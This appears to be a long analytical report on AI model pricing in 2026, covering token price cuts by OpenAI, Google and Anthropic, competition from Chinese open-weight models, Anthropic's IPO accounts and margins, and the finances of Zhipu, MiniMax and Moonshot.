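Google's price list is harder to read as a series of cuts, because many of its low prices are temporary. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, the most expensive models in the Gemini 4 range, at $2 and $10 until 30 November. These prices were due to double to $4 and $20 on 1 December. The smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 and $3.75 until the end of the year, when its prices are also due to double.

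At the temporary price, the agent's job costs $1.08 on Carbon, 21% less than on the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the full price it costs $2.16, 59% more than on 3.1 Pro. The same job on 3.8 Flash costs 54% less than on the earlier 3.5 Flash while the temporary price lasts, but only 7% less at the full price. Google has raised the price of its cheapest tier, from $0.25 and $1.50 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to $0.30 and $2.50 for 3.5 Flash-Lite.

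### Credits, discounts and charges for speed

Under Google's promotion, customers pay the full rate and get half of their net spending back as credit, which they can presumably spend only with Google. Google also lets developers use 3.8 Flash for free within limits, and uses what they send to improve its products.

Anthropic gives new users a small amount of free credit and negotiates volume discounts case by case, so list prices overstate what the largest customers pay by an unknown amount. A small number of very large customers bring in most of what the two labs earn from businesses, and a lab could cut prices sharply for them without changing its price list.

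Credits can cost a lab less than their face value. Suppose a lab gives a customer $1 million in credits and spends 40 cents to serve each dollar of usage. If the customer uses the credits for work it wouldn't otherwise have bought, they cost the lab $400,000. If the customer would have paid for that work anyway, the lab loses the full $1 million in revenue. Credits therefore make most sense for winning new customers or keeping those about to leave.

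Labs also charge different prices for different speeds. Most Claude and GPT models cost half as much when the customer can wait for a batch of results. OpenAI sells its fastest service for GPT-6.2 Astra at $24 and $120, and plans to double those prices in March 2027. Anthropic charges $16 and $80 for a faster version of Fable 5.2. A lab can't charge each buyer according to what failures cost them, but charging for speed partly solves this problem, because buyers in a hurry pay more while those with routine work, who could more easily switch to an open model, pay less. So a falling list price doesn't necessarily mean that a lab earns less from its most valuable customers.

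### What an 80% cut requires

If OpenAI cuts Luna's price by 80%, customers have to use five times as much of it to bring in the same revenue. OpenAI then also has to serve five times as many tokens. To keep its gross profit (revenue minus serving costs) the same, it needs more use than that:

*Increase in use needed = old gross profit per token ÷ new gross profit per token*

The table shows how many times as much use a lab needs after cuts of different sizes. The gross margins are assumptions.

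| Price cut | To keep revenue | To keep gross profit: 60% margin, same serving cost per token | 60% margin, serving cost per token down 30% | 90% margin, same serving cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 33% | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times | 2.7 times | 2.3 times |
| 80% | 5 times | impossible | impossible | 9 times |

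At a 60% margin, tokens that sold for $1.00 cost $0.40 to serve. After an 80% price cut they sell for $0.20, so the lab loses $0.20 on them, and more use increases the loss. A lab can therefore afford such a cut only if the model had a very high margin to begin with or its serving cost also fell steeply.

Lower prices may increase use a lot, but probably not by that much. In October, the average token price American businesses paid fell by 21% and their use grew by about 29%, according to the Ramp figures described earlier. If demand for Luna were equally sensitive to price, an 80% cut would increase its use about 5.7 times. Revenue would rise by 14%, but gross profit would fall by 37%, assuming a 90% margin before the cut and an unchanged serving cost per token. This estimate is probably optimistic, because some of October's growth would have happened without lower prices.

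Cheap models also take work from expensive ones. The agent's job cost $0.14 on Luna after the July cut, using the cached price listed in *Sol now costs over 20% less*, compared with $3.40 on Sol. OpenAI therefore needs 25 Luna jobs to replace the revenue from one Sol job. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the July cuts, nevertheless suggests that customers use Sol to plan a piece of coding and Luna to carry it out. OpenAI may have reasoned that these customers would otherwise have used a cheaper model from another company for the coding.

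### Falling serving costs

OpenAI attributes the July price cuts to efficiency. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol, working under human direction, rewrote low-level software, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20%. It also says that Sol's experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Willison (2026) quotes a more technical account, in which Sol found calculations that could be done in advance, skipped or run in parallel so that chips spent less time idle.

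If those two gains are separate, they lower the serving cost per token by roughly 30% in total. That is more than enough to explain Terra's 20% price cut, but not Luna's 80% cut. With a 30% lower serving cost, Luna would earn a gross profit at its new price only if its gross margin at launch had been above 71%. OpenAI also credits years of improvements in how it builds and serves models, but gives no figures. Those may explain why Luna was cheap to run, but most of them must already have existed when OpenAI announced the launch price on 26 June.

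Lower costs don't normally lead a company to cut its price by 80% unless it faces competition. If a seller without competitors loses the same number of sales for each extra dollar it charges, it makes the most profit by passing on half of any cost saving. If serving cost was 40% of Luna's price, such a seller would have cut the price by only 20% even if serving had become free. Economists also often assume that a 1% price cut raises sales by the same percentage at every price. The most profitable price then falls in proportion to cost, so an 80% price cut would require an 80% fall in serving cost.

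Luna's cost may have fallen by much more than OpenAI's figures suggest. OpenAI might also have set the launch price too high and noticed quickly. If neither is true, competition probably explains a good part of the price cut.

### Competition from Chinese models

The speed of the cut is the best evidence that Chinese models contributed to it. Labs often wait months before cutting a model's price, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), but OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra three weeks after making them widely available. Moonshot launched K3 during those three weeks and published its weights three days before the cut. Axios wrote that cheaper Chinese models had put more pressure on both labs to prove that their models were worth the money. In August, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) said the labs were fighting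 to keep customers who were switching to Chinese alternatives.

But K3 is an unlikely reason for the cut to Luna, which already cost only a third as much as K3 for input and 40% as much for output. If OpenAI was responding to a Chinese lab, it was more likely DeepSeek than Moonshot. Luna's output price was $6, compared with $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. The July cut lowered Luna's price to $1.20, and GPT-6 Luna, at $0.50, is cheaper than DeepSeek V4.

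K3 is a more plausible reason for the cuts to Sol, K3's nearest OpenAI competitor. OpenAI did not change Sol's price in July, two weeks after K3's launch, but cut it three weeks later. At the promotional price, the agent's job still cost $2.52 on Sol, compared with $1.89 on K3. Only GPT-6 Sol, in September, was cheaper than K3.

The evidence is thinner for Anthropic. Ars Technica cites Anthropic's marketing of Opus 5 as frontier intelligence at half the price of Fable 5. Opus 5 was better than Fable 5 at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, so some Fable customers could halve their bills by switching. But every Opus model since Opus 4.5 had cost $5 and $25, so Anthropic hadn't lowered any price. Its biggest cut to Opus, from $15 and $75, came with Opus 4.5, well before K3.

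Liu attributes the labs' price cuts to Chinese competition and points out that GLM-5.2's output cost less than half as much as Sonnet 5's in August. That gap gave Anthropic a reason not to raise Sonnet's price to $15, but Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI instead, which had cut Terra to $12 eleven days before Anthropic cancelled the planned increase.

### Competition between the American labs

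OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly ended up at the same price. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 and $50, the same as Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Two months later Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, and by 21 November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price. GPT-6 Sol launched at Sonnet 5's price of $2 and $10. No open model set the price of $8 and $40, since the best one at the time, K3.1 Pro, cost a quarter as much and was clearly weaker. Competition between the two labs, perhaps helped by lower serving costs, therefore best explains the November cuts to their top models.

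The June report also supports this explanation, since it describes OpenAI as preparing for cuts by Anthropic. K3 hadn't been released by then, so it can't have been the original cause, but other Chinese models could have been. Caixin wrote in the same article that companies unhappy with rising AI bills were already moving to cheaper models, some of them Chinese.

The American labs' price cuts may also have led Moonshot to cut its own price. It launched K3.1 Pro at $2 and $10, the price OpenAI had set for GPT-6 Sol a month earlier and Anthropic had introduced for Sonnet 5 nearly four months earlier. By then K3's old price of $3 and $15 was higher than that of two strong American models.

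New American open models can't have caused the summer price cuts, because Meta didn't release the weights of Muse Spark Open until October, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made most of the price changes to their cheaper models.

The causes are also hard to separate because they interact. Chinese models gave customers an alternative, which made it riskier for either OpenAI or Anthropic to charge more than the other. Lower serving costs then made it affordable to cut prices in response. The companies' explanations don't show how much each cause contributed. OpenAI has a reason to credit its engineers, because admitting that customers were leaving would make its pricing power look weak. Anthropic has given no reason for its cuts.

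Google's plan to double prices suggests that it doesn't expect open models to keep pushing them down. But Anthropic dropped a planned 50% increase for Sonnet 5 three weeks before it was due, and Google could do the same. A better test will be whether Google's customers are still paying the higher prices, and still buying as much, in early 2027.

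## What the accounts show about margins

Price lists show how much less the labs now charge per token, but not how the cuts affected their margins. The best evidence so far is Anthropic's accounts, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November.

### Anthropic's results in 2026

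The table's figures come from Sacra and from the amendment, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. "Compute" means the chips and data centers that Anthropic pays for. Some figures for the first two quarters are derived from Anthropic's totals and ratios.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
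| Compute and infrastructure expense | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of that expense | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |

The timing fits the commoditization argument. K3 came out two weeks into the third quarter, when Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, it earned less revenue per dollar of compute, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

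But the operating loss resulted from a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for a program that matches employees' charitable donations, and had little to do with competition. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. That is the same margin as in the second quarter, if that quarter included no similar charge.

The much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, is even weaker evidence about prices. About $94 billion of it came from convertible notes and similar financing, which investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required it to record the increase as a loss. It paid out no cash for this, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the same nine months.

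Slower growth could mean customers were leaving for cheaper models, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers other explanations: users disliked several versions of Opus, Fable's data retention rules put some customers off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people, and demand may dip in the summer. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October, about 18% above the third quarter's average.

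Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, still below the first quarter's 72 cents.

### Why this ratio is not a gross margin

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense covers training new models and other work as well as serving customers, so the ratio alone isn't enough to calculate the gross margin. The table shows the margin if different shares of that expense were spent on serving customers. It leaves out other direct costs, such as customer support.

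| Share of compute expense spent on serving | Gross margin, second quarter | Gross margin, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 42% |
| 75% | 64% | 56% |
| 60% | 71% | 65% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |

If Anthropic trained more in the third quarter and the share spent on serving fell from 60% to 50%, its gross margin stayed at 71%. The fall from $2.08 to $1.72 would then reflect more training rather than a squeeze on what Anthropic earns from customers. If the share stayed the same, the gross margin fell by five to ten points.

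### How much of the fall came from price cuts

Anthropic reported in the amendment that higher use raised its revenue between the second and third quarters, but that "price reductions introduced as part of new model versions and contractual discounts" offset about $600 million of the gain (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so without the price cuts and discounts the same use would have added about $6.0 billion.

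Adding the $600 million back raises third-quarter revenue to about $17.6 billion, or $1.78 per dollar of compute. The price cuts therefore account for 6 cents, or about a sixth, of the 36-cent fall in revenue per dollar of compute.

Anthropic blamed its weaker margin mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, about half of its compute expense for the quarter. It said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. How much of the fall this explains depends on how much more the short-term compute cost. The next table shows what the ratio would have been if Anthropic had paid multi-year prices for all its compute.

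| If short-term compute costs this much more | Compute expense at multi-year prices | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $9.9bn | $1.72 |
| 25% | $8.9bn | $1.91 |
| 50% | $8.2bn | $2.07 |
| 100% | $7.4bn | $2.30 |

If short-term compute cost 50% more, that alone would explain almost the whole fall. Combined with the price cuts, 40% more would be enough. These figures are upper estimates, because Anthropic may have bought some short-term compute in the second quarter too.

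Price cuts look more important when measured against profit. Anthropic reports an adjusted operating margin that leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. It fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. (Anthropic had earlier shown prospective investors a third-quarter figure of 11%, according to Patience.)

| Share of revenue | Second quarter | Third quarter |
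|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | 48% | 58% |
| Other costs, adjusted | 33% | 27% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

With the $600 million added back, the third-quarter margin would have been about 18%, so the price cuts lowered it by about three points and reduced adjusted profit by roughly a fifth. That accounts for most of the four-point fall, but the fall would have been larger if Anthropic's other costs had not grown more slowly than its revenue. Short-term compute probably lowered the margin more than the price cuts did. If it cost 50% more than multi-year compute, it lowered the margin by nearly ten points.

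### What the $600 million leaves out

The calculation assumes that customers would have used Claude just as much at the old prices. If they would have bought 3.4% fewer tokens, the price cuts did not reduce Anthropic's revenue, although serving the extra tokens still cost money. If many would have left for OpenAI or Kimi, Anthropic earned more revenue with the cuts than it would have without them.

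The figure also doesn't separate cuts made in response to Chinese models from any made in response to OpenAI's or to pass on lower serving costs. Large customers normally get contractual discounts, and Anthropic has many such customers. About 250 each spent more than $10 million in the year to September, and the five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue over the first nine months.

However, the $600 million probably leaves out revenue lost when customers chose a cheaper model. A company that moved routine work from Opus to Sonnet paid Anthropic less even if prices stayed the same, and one that moved it to K3 paid Anthropic nothing for that work. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that its customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Any losses to cheaper models were small compared with that growth, though they could still have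 been large in dollars.

The figure also excludes most of the autumn price cuts. The third quarter ended on 30 September, about when Opus 5.5 went on sale at 20% less than Opus 5 and well before Fable 5.2 became cheaper. Customers who pay by use brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. Opus accounted for about 40% of American businesses' spending on Anthropic in July. If it had the same share of pay-by-use revenue, a 20% price cut would reduce quarterly revenue by about $1.1 billion at the third quarter's level of use. That is nearly twice the effect of the earlier cuts, so the fourth-quarter accounts will be a harder test of whether margins hold up.

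Falling token prices most directly affect revenue from customers who pay by the token rather than by subscription. That complicates Hawley's view that Anthropic was better placed than OpenAI because it sells to businesses.

### The filing on competitors

Anthropic warns in the filing that others may copy its models by distillation, which could make its products less distinctive and let competitors launch cheaper ones. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), it also warns that stricter rules in Western countries could let competitors elsewhere develop and release products faster.

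These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic expects a squeeze. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this list fills 94 of the prospectus's 335 pages. Anthropic's stated plans are better evidence. Mowshowitz reads the core of its business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. That fits the earlier point that a lab facing fast followers has to keep spending on new models to keep its premium.

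PitchBook took a more optimistic view before the filing. It expected benchmark leads to fade within a year or so, but thought customers would stay because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is built into their software development and compliance systems. It argued that open-weight models narrow the gap in test scores without replacing that integration. The retention figure is consistent with this, but it mostly covers a period before K3.

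Customers can also leave for reasons other than price. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, a legal software company, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

### Why the compute commitments matter

By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, and a cumulative $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Most of the rest is due by 2045. Payments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, compared with an annualized compute expense of $39 billion in the third quarter.

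Multi-year contracts should help Anthropic's margins at first, since they replace expensive short-term compute. But Anthropic has to pay for the chips even if customers don't need them.

This example covers the year to September 2027 and treats the $70 billion due as that year's compute cost. It assumes that Anthropic would sell $120 billion of services at current prices, 50% more than October's annualized revenue, and that its other costs are $25 billion. A competitor then offers a similar model for less. Anthropic can either cut prices by 20% and keep all its customers, or keep its prices and lose 20% of its usage.

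| | No new competitor | Prices cut by 20% | Use falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $120bn | $96bn | $96bn |
| Compute | $70bn | $70bn | $70bn |
| Other costs | $25bn | $25bn | $25bn |
| Operating result | $25bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Operating result if Anthropic could return unneeded chips | $25bn | $1bn | $8bn |

Either way, a 20% loss of revenue removes nearly all the profit. If half the compute serves customers, as in the last row, returning a fifth of those chips would save $7 billion. Anthropic can't return them, so it would accept a price cut of up to 20% to keep the customers, rather than up to about 14% if it could. Large compute commitments therefore make a price war more likely and more damaging, because a lab with idle chips gains from almost any price that covers its power bill.

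The outcome is better if lower prices increase use. If use grew by 25% after the price cut and more efficient software let the same chips handle it, Anthropic's profit would return to $25 billion. If Anthropic instead had to buy the extra compute at short notice for 50% more, that would cost about $13 billion, leaving a profit of about $12 billion.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what falls due in the following year. PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes estimated that if Anthropic's AI spending exceeded $600 billion before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up, the company's value would fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion, an 11% loss for investors.

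### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI hasn't published its accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited results for 2025 and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. About half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its investors.

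Before K3 existed, OpenAI lost $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. Even if its revenue had doubled at no extra cost, it would still have lost about $8 billion. Price competition can't have been the main reason for a loss that large, though it could make the loss harder to eliminate.

The 2025 figures are also a poor guide to OpenAI's margins now. Anthropic lost $2.1 billion from operations on $1.2 billion of revenue in the first half of 2025 and made its first operating profit a year later. In October 2026 the Financial Times put OpenAI's annualized revenue closer to $50 billion than to the widely reported $70 billion. That is nearly four times its 2025 revenue, but it doesn't measure costs. Patience also cautions that the labs calculate annualized revenue differently.

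OpenAI has not published its accounts, so nobody outside the company can tell what the 80% cut to Luna's price did to its margins. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, suggests that OpenAI's consumer business and accelerating revenue could make its accounts look better than Anthropic's. OpenAI plans to list in 2027 and would then have to publish them. Until then, it has the advantage of being able to study Anthropic's margins. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices with those margins in mind, which would squeeze Anthropic even without competition from Moonshot.

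Google's accounts can't settle the question either. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports results for broad segments such as Google Services and Google Cloud, and Gemini contributes to both. When Gemini makes Search more useful, Alphabet records the added income as advertising revenue. Google also trains and runs its models on its own chips, so it has no outside bill to compare with Gemini's revenue.

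Another reason Google Cloud's results are hard to interpret is that Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion with Google's cloud, and Google sells Claude there alongside Gemini. The cloud division's profit could therefore rise because Google rents chips to Anthropic, even if Google earns little or nothing on its own models.

### How investors valued Anthropic

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 range given two days earlier in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

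Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97, up 17%, on a day when worries about AI pushed the main American share indexes to seven-month lows. Investors evidently wanted the shares even though they were nervous about AI companies in general.

Reports of Anthropic's value differ. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, gives $1.3 trillion at the close, while CBS News says the value briefly passed $2 trillion when the shares reached $114.99. Share prices alone can't explain the gap, so the two figures are probably based on different numbers of shares. Even the lower figure is about a third more than the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May, before K3 came out.

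That rise is evidence against a severe squeeze, or at least against investors expecting one, though they may still have taken the risk into account. Bankers had talked of $2 trillion before the listing, and some investors thought $1.4 to $1.5 trillion more realistic. Prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by only about 4% after the first third-quarter figures, though Mowshowitz thinks traders already knew about the difficult period. The share price can't show how much of any discount was due to Chinese models rather than OpenAI, compute costs or interest rates.

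Opinions on future profits vary widely. The investment bank Needham began covering the shares with a target of $150, 81% above the offer price, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "cannot assure you" that revenue will keep growing.

The revenue Anthropic would need to support a value of $1.3 trillion depends on the margin it can eventually earn. If investors paid 25 times its yearly profit, that value would require a profit of $52 billion. Ignoring tax, Anthropic would need about $173 billion of revenue at a 30% margin, a little over twice October's annualized figure, or about $347 billion at the third quarter's adjusted margin of 15%.

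## Whether Chinese labs can keep supplying cheap open models

K3's weights will stay available whatever happens to Moonshot. But closed labs keep improving their models, so open models can hold prices down for long only if someone keeps paying to train new ones. Most of the strongest open models come from a few Chinese companies, and the two that publish accounts are losing money.

### Moonshot's revenue and its shortage of chips

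Moonshot's annualized revenue passed $100 million in early March, according to 华尔街见闻's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026). It reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June, according to Stanciuc's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (2026). K3 then more than tripled that figure, which Moonshot told investors had passed $1 billion in August, and the company was aiming for $2 billion by year-end, according to 杨's *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (2026).

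In early October, Bloomberg's sources still put the figure at about $1 billion, 华尔街见闻 reported. If both figures are right, growth slowed sharply after the first rush, and Moonshot had less than three months to double its sales.

On 19 July, two days after K3 came out in China, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. It said that requests over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached the capacity of its chips, according to 虎嗅's *月之暗面，为什么需要一场闪电式IPO？* (2026). Chips were scarce across China, where demand for AI computing was 417% higher in the first quarter than a year earlier, while supply was only 128% higher.

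More subscribers might not have made Moonshot more money. Huxiu (虎嗅) estimates that someone who has two long conversations a day can cost more to serve than the 59 yuan (about $8.80) they pay each month. That fee comes to about 15 cents per conversation, enough to buy 30,000 tokens of new input and 4,000 of output at K3's list price. A conversation about a long document can easily use more than that, though Moonshot's serving cost is probably below its list price.

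Moonshot has covered the gap by raising money. It raised over $2 billion in May from investors including Meituan and the state-owned phone company China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). 凤凰网 reported that it raised more than $3.5 billion in a round that closed on 29 July, and began the next round a week later. Nobody outside the company knows how large its losses are, but it raised over $5.5 billion in about three months while taking in less than $100 million a month, so it evidently plans to spend far more than it earns.

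### What Zhipu and MiniMax earn

Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax have to publish accounts because they are listed in Hong Kong. The table shows their results for the first half of 2026, taken from *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) and *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜, 2026). Zhipu's figures use a rate of 6.73 yuan to the dollar. The adjusted loss excludes items such as stock-based pay.

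| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142m | $117m |
| Revenue growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Gross margin a year earlier | 50.0% | 12.1% |
| Research and development | $317m | $297m |
| Net loss | $308m | $358m |
| Adjusted loss | $292m | $293m |
| Adjusted loss a year earlier | $260m | $139m |

Both companies spent more than twice their revenue on research. Their gross margins were well below Anthropic's. Anthropic's margin was between 42% and 71% in the third quarter if at least half of its compute expense went to serving customers. So the Chinese labs' low prices leave them little to spend on the next model.

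Zhipu's overall gross margin fell because its business changed. A year earlier, it mostly installed models on customers' own machines, which earned a good margin. Now 86.5% of its revenue comes from selling access to models it runs itself. The gross margin on those sales rose from −0.4% to 24.6%.

That margin may have risen much further since then. Zhipu says its serving cost per token fell by about 80% during the half-year, and that its average price roughly doubled between January and the end of August. If it was breaking even on each token in January, those two changes would have raised its margin to about 90%. Either most of the improvement came too late to show in the half-year accounts, or the 80% figure leaves out some costs, such as idle chips.

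Zhipu took in nearly as much revenue in August as in the whole first half of the year, which puts its annualized revenue at $1.6 billion, according to 虎嗅's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). It aims to raise that to $3 billion by the end of the year. The next table shows what Zhipu's half-year profit or loss would be at each of those rates if its gross margin and other costs stayed the same.

| | First half of 2026 | At August's rate | At the year-end target |
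|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142m | $800m | $1,500m |
| Gross profit at 26.4% | $37m | $211m | $396m |
| Research and other costs | $357m | $357m | $357m |
| Operating result | −$320m | −$146m | +$39m |

On these assumptions, Zhipu would just about break even at its target. But the target counts annualized orders, some of which may not become revenue, and research costs won't stay the same. Zhipu plans to use 40% of the chips it buys with its latest funding for research and training, according to *智谱分析师交流会* (李, 2026).

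### Higher prices and lower share prices

Zhipu raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter, yet use reportedly grew by 400%. By the end of August, token use was more than 40 times its January level, despite the doubled prices. At first glance, this growth suggests that customers don't treat models as interchangeable, and the longer record looks like stronger evidence than the first quarter alone.

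But Zhipu was short of chips for much of that time. It limited sales of its coding subscription to 500 places a day, and when it lifted the limit around the end of July, sales rose more than 15-fold. A company with more customers than it can serve can raise its price without selling any less, so the price rises are weak evidence of customer loyalty. The rises show that a chip shortage can keep open models from getting cheaper, at least for customers who buy access from the makers.

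Investors reacted to K3 as if it would take customers from other Chinese labs. On 17 July, the day K3 came out in China, Zhipu's shares fell 28% and MiniMax's fell 15%. 虎嗅 attributes the falls to K3 alone. It makes sense that a strong open model would hurt Zhipu and MiniMax more than OpenAI, because the two labs' customers had already accepted a Chinese model and could switch by changing a few lines of code.

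Both shares had been falling before K3, though. By 20 July Zhipu was down nearly 70% from its June peak and MiniMax was down 85% from its high. Early investors were becoming free to sell, and newer listings gave buyers other AI companies to choose from. Zhipu's annualized revenue also kept growing after K3 came out, from $1 billion in early July to $1.8 billion in the first half of September, which more than made up for any customers it lost to K3.

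Competition is clearer among cheaper models. In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash at about a tenth of GLM-5.2's price, and OpenAI had similarly cut Luna's price by 80% a few weeks earlier. Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, told analysts that a given level of intelligence will keep getting cheaper, but that models which make new tasks possible can still command a good price, according to 吕 (2026), in *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*. American labs say the same about their own flagships.

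### How long investors will pay

Going public hasn't yet forced Zhipu to make a profit, and public investors have mainly helped to pay for its cheap models. It raised about $4 billion by selling shares in July and another $5 billion in shares and debt in September, about 60 times its revenue for the first half of the year.

Zhipu's next share sale will be harder. Its shares fell 10% to HK$323.60 on the morning of 20 November, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱港股跌超10%* (2026). That was 73% below their price at the end of August, but still nearly three times the listing price. American shares had dropped to seven-month lows the day before, so competition from open models wasn't the only cause. To raise another $4 billion at November's price, Zhipu would have to issue new shares equal to nearly 17% of its enlarged capital, compared with 4.25% in July.

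Zhipu also has 20.14 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of bonds that mature in 2027, which holders can convert into shares at HK$892.50 each, according to Z.AI's *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), the company's monthly return to the stock exchange. No holder would want to convert at November's share price, so unless the shares nearly triple, Zhipu will have to repay the $3 billion or borrow it again. It has also said that it won't sell shares to new investors before its planned listing in Shanghai.

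This matters for Moonshot because buyers of its shares will compare it with Zhipu. At HK$323.60 a share, Zhipu was worth about $20 billion, or 11 times its annualized revenue in September. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation is about 50 times its own annualized revenue. If investors eventually pay 25 times yearly profit, Moonshot needs to make $2 billion a year in profit to support that valuation, which equals the total annualized revenue it hopes to reach by December.

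Shareholders who want profit could push Moonshot to raise prices. But competition from American labs may already have led it to price K3.1 Pro below K3, so spending less on research or charging for its weights may be easier.

### Backers and chips

Some backers have reasons to support open models even if the models don't make money. Alibaba can recover its spending through its cloud business. China Mobile invested in Moonshot and signed a cooperation agreement with Zhipu in November, according to 第一财经's *智谱跌超3%* (2026). President Xi Jinping has praised China's advances in low-cost AI, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*. This support doesn't commit the government to covering any lab's losses, but it makes a leading lab less likely to run out of money.

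Running a Chinese lab has also been fairly cheap, so a few rich backers could pay for several. At the first half's rate, Zhipu spends about $630 million a year on research and development, an amount Anthropic spent on compute every six days in the third quarter. DeepSeek's models probably limit American prices for routine work more than K3 does, yet its revenue was only about 475 million yuan ($71 million) in the first seven months of the year.

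Costs are rising fast, however. MiniMax's research spending more than doubled in a year. Zhipu expects to use its September funding to buy nearly 100,000 chips for about 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion), which equals seven years of research spending at the old rate.

Zhipu says that after the purchase, a lack of chips will no longer be the main limit on its revenue in the short term. It already runs models for customers on about 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Its board secretary, Xiao Lei, said the main question about these chips was now whether they made economic sense, rather than whether they could run the models. American export rules affect how quickly Chinese labs can expand, but Zhipu's chip shortage had eased by September.

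### Charging for weights or keeping them

The most likely change is that labs keep training models but give less away. In June, Zhipu itself could serve only about 10% of the demand for its models. Most of the rest went to other companies hosting its published weights.

If those hosts had charged Zhipu's prices and handled the other 90%, a 30% share of their revenue would have brought Zhipu 2.7 times as much as its own sales, with almost no serving costs. That share is the most Moonshot has asked for. Zhipu couldn't have served those customers itself, so it lost few sales by publishing the weights, but it had a strong reason to start charging the hosts.

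Zhipu now requires cloud companies that sell access to models and have more than $10 billion in revenue to pass a security review and get a commercial licence before offering its most advanced model. Amazon began selling GLM-5.3 in October and pays Zhipu based on usage. Zhipu's revenue threshold is 500 times the $20 million in K3's licence, so smaller hosts can still compete freely.

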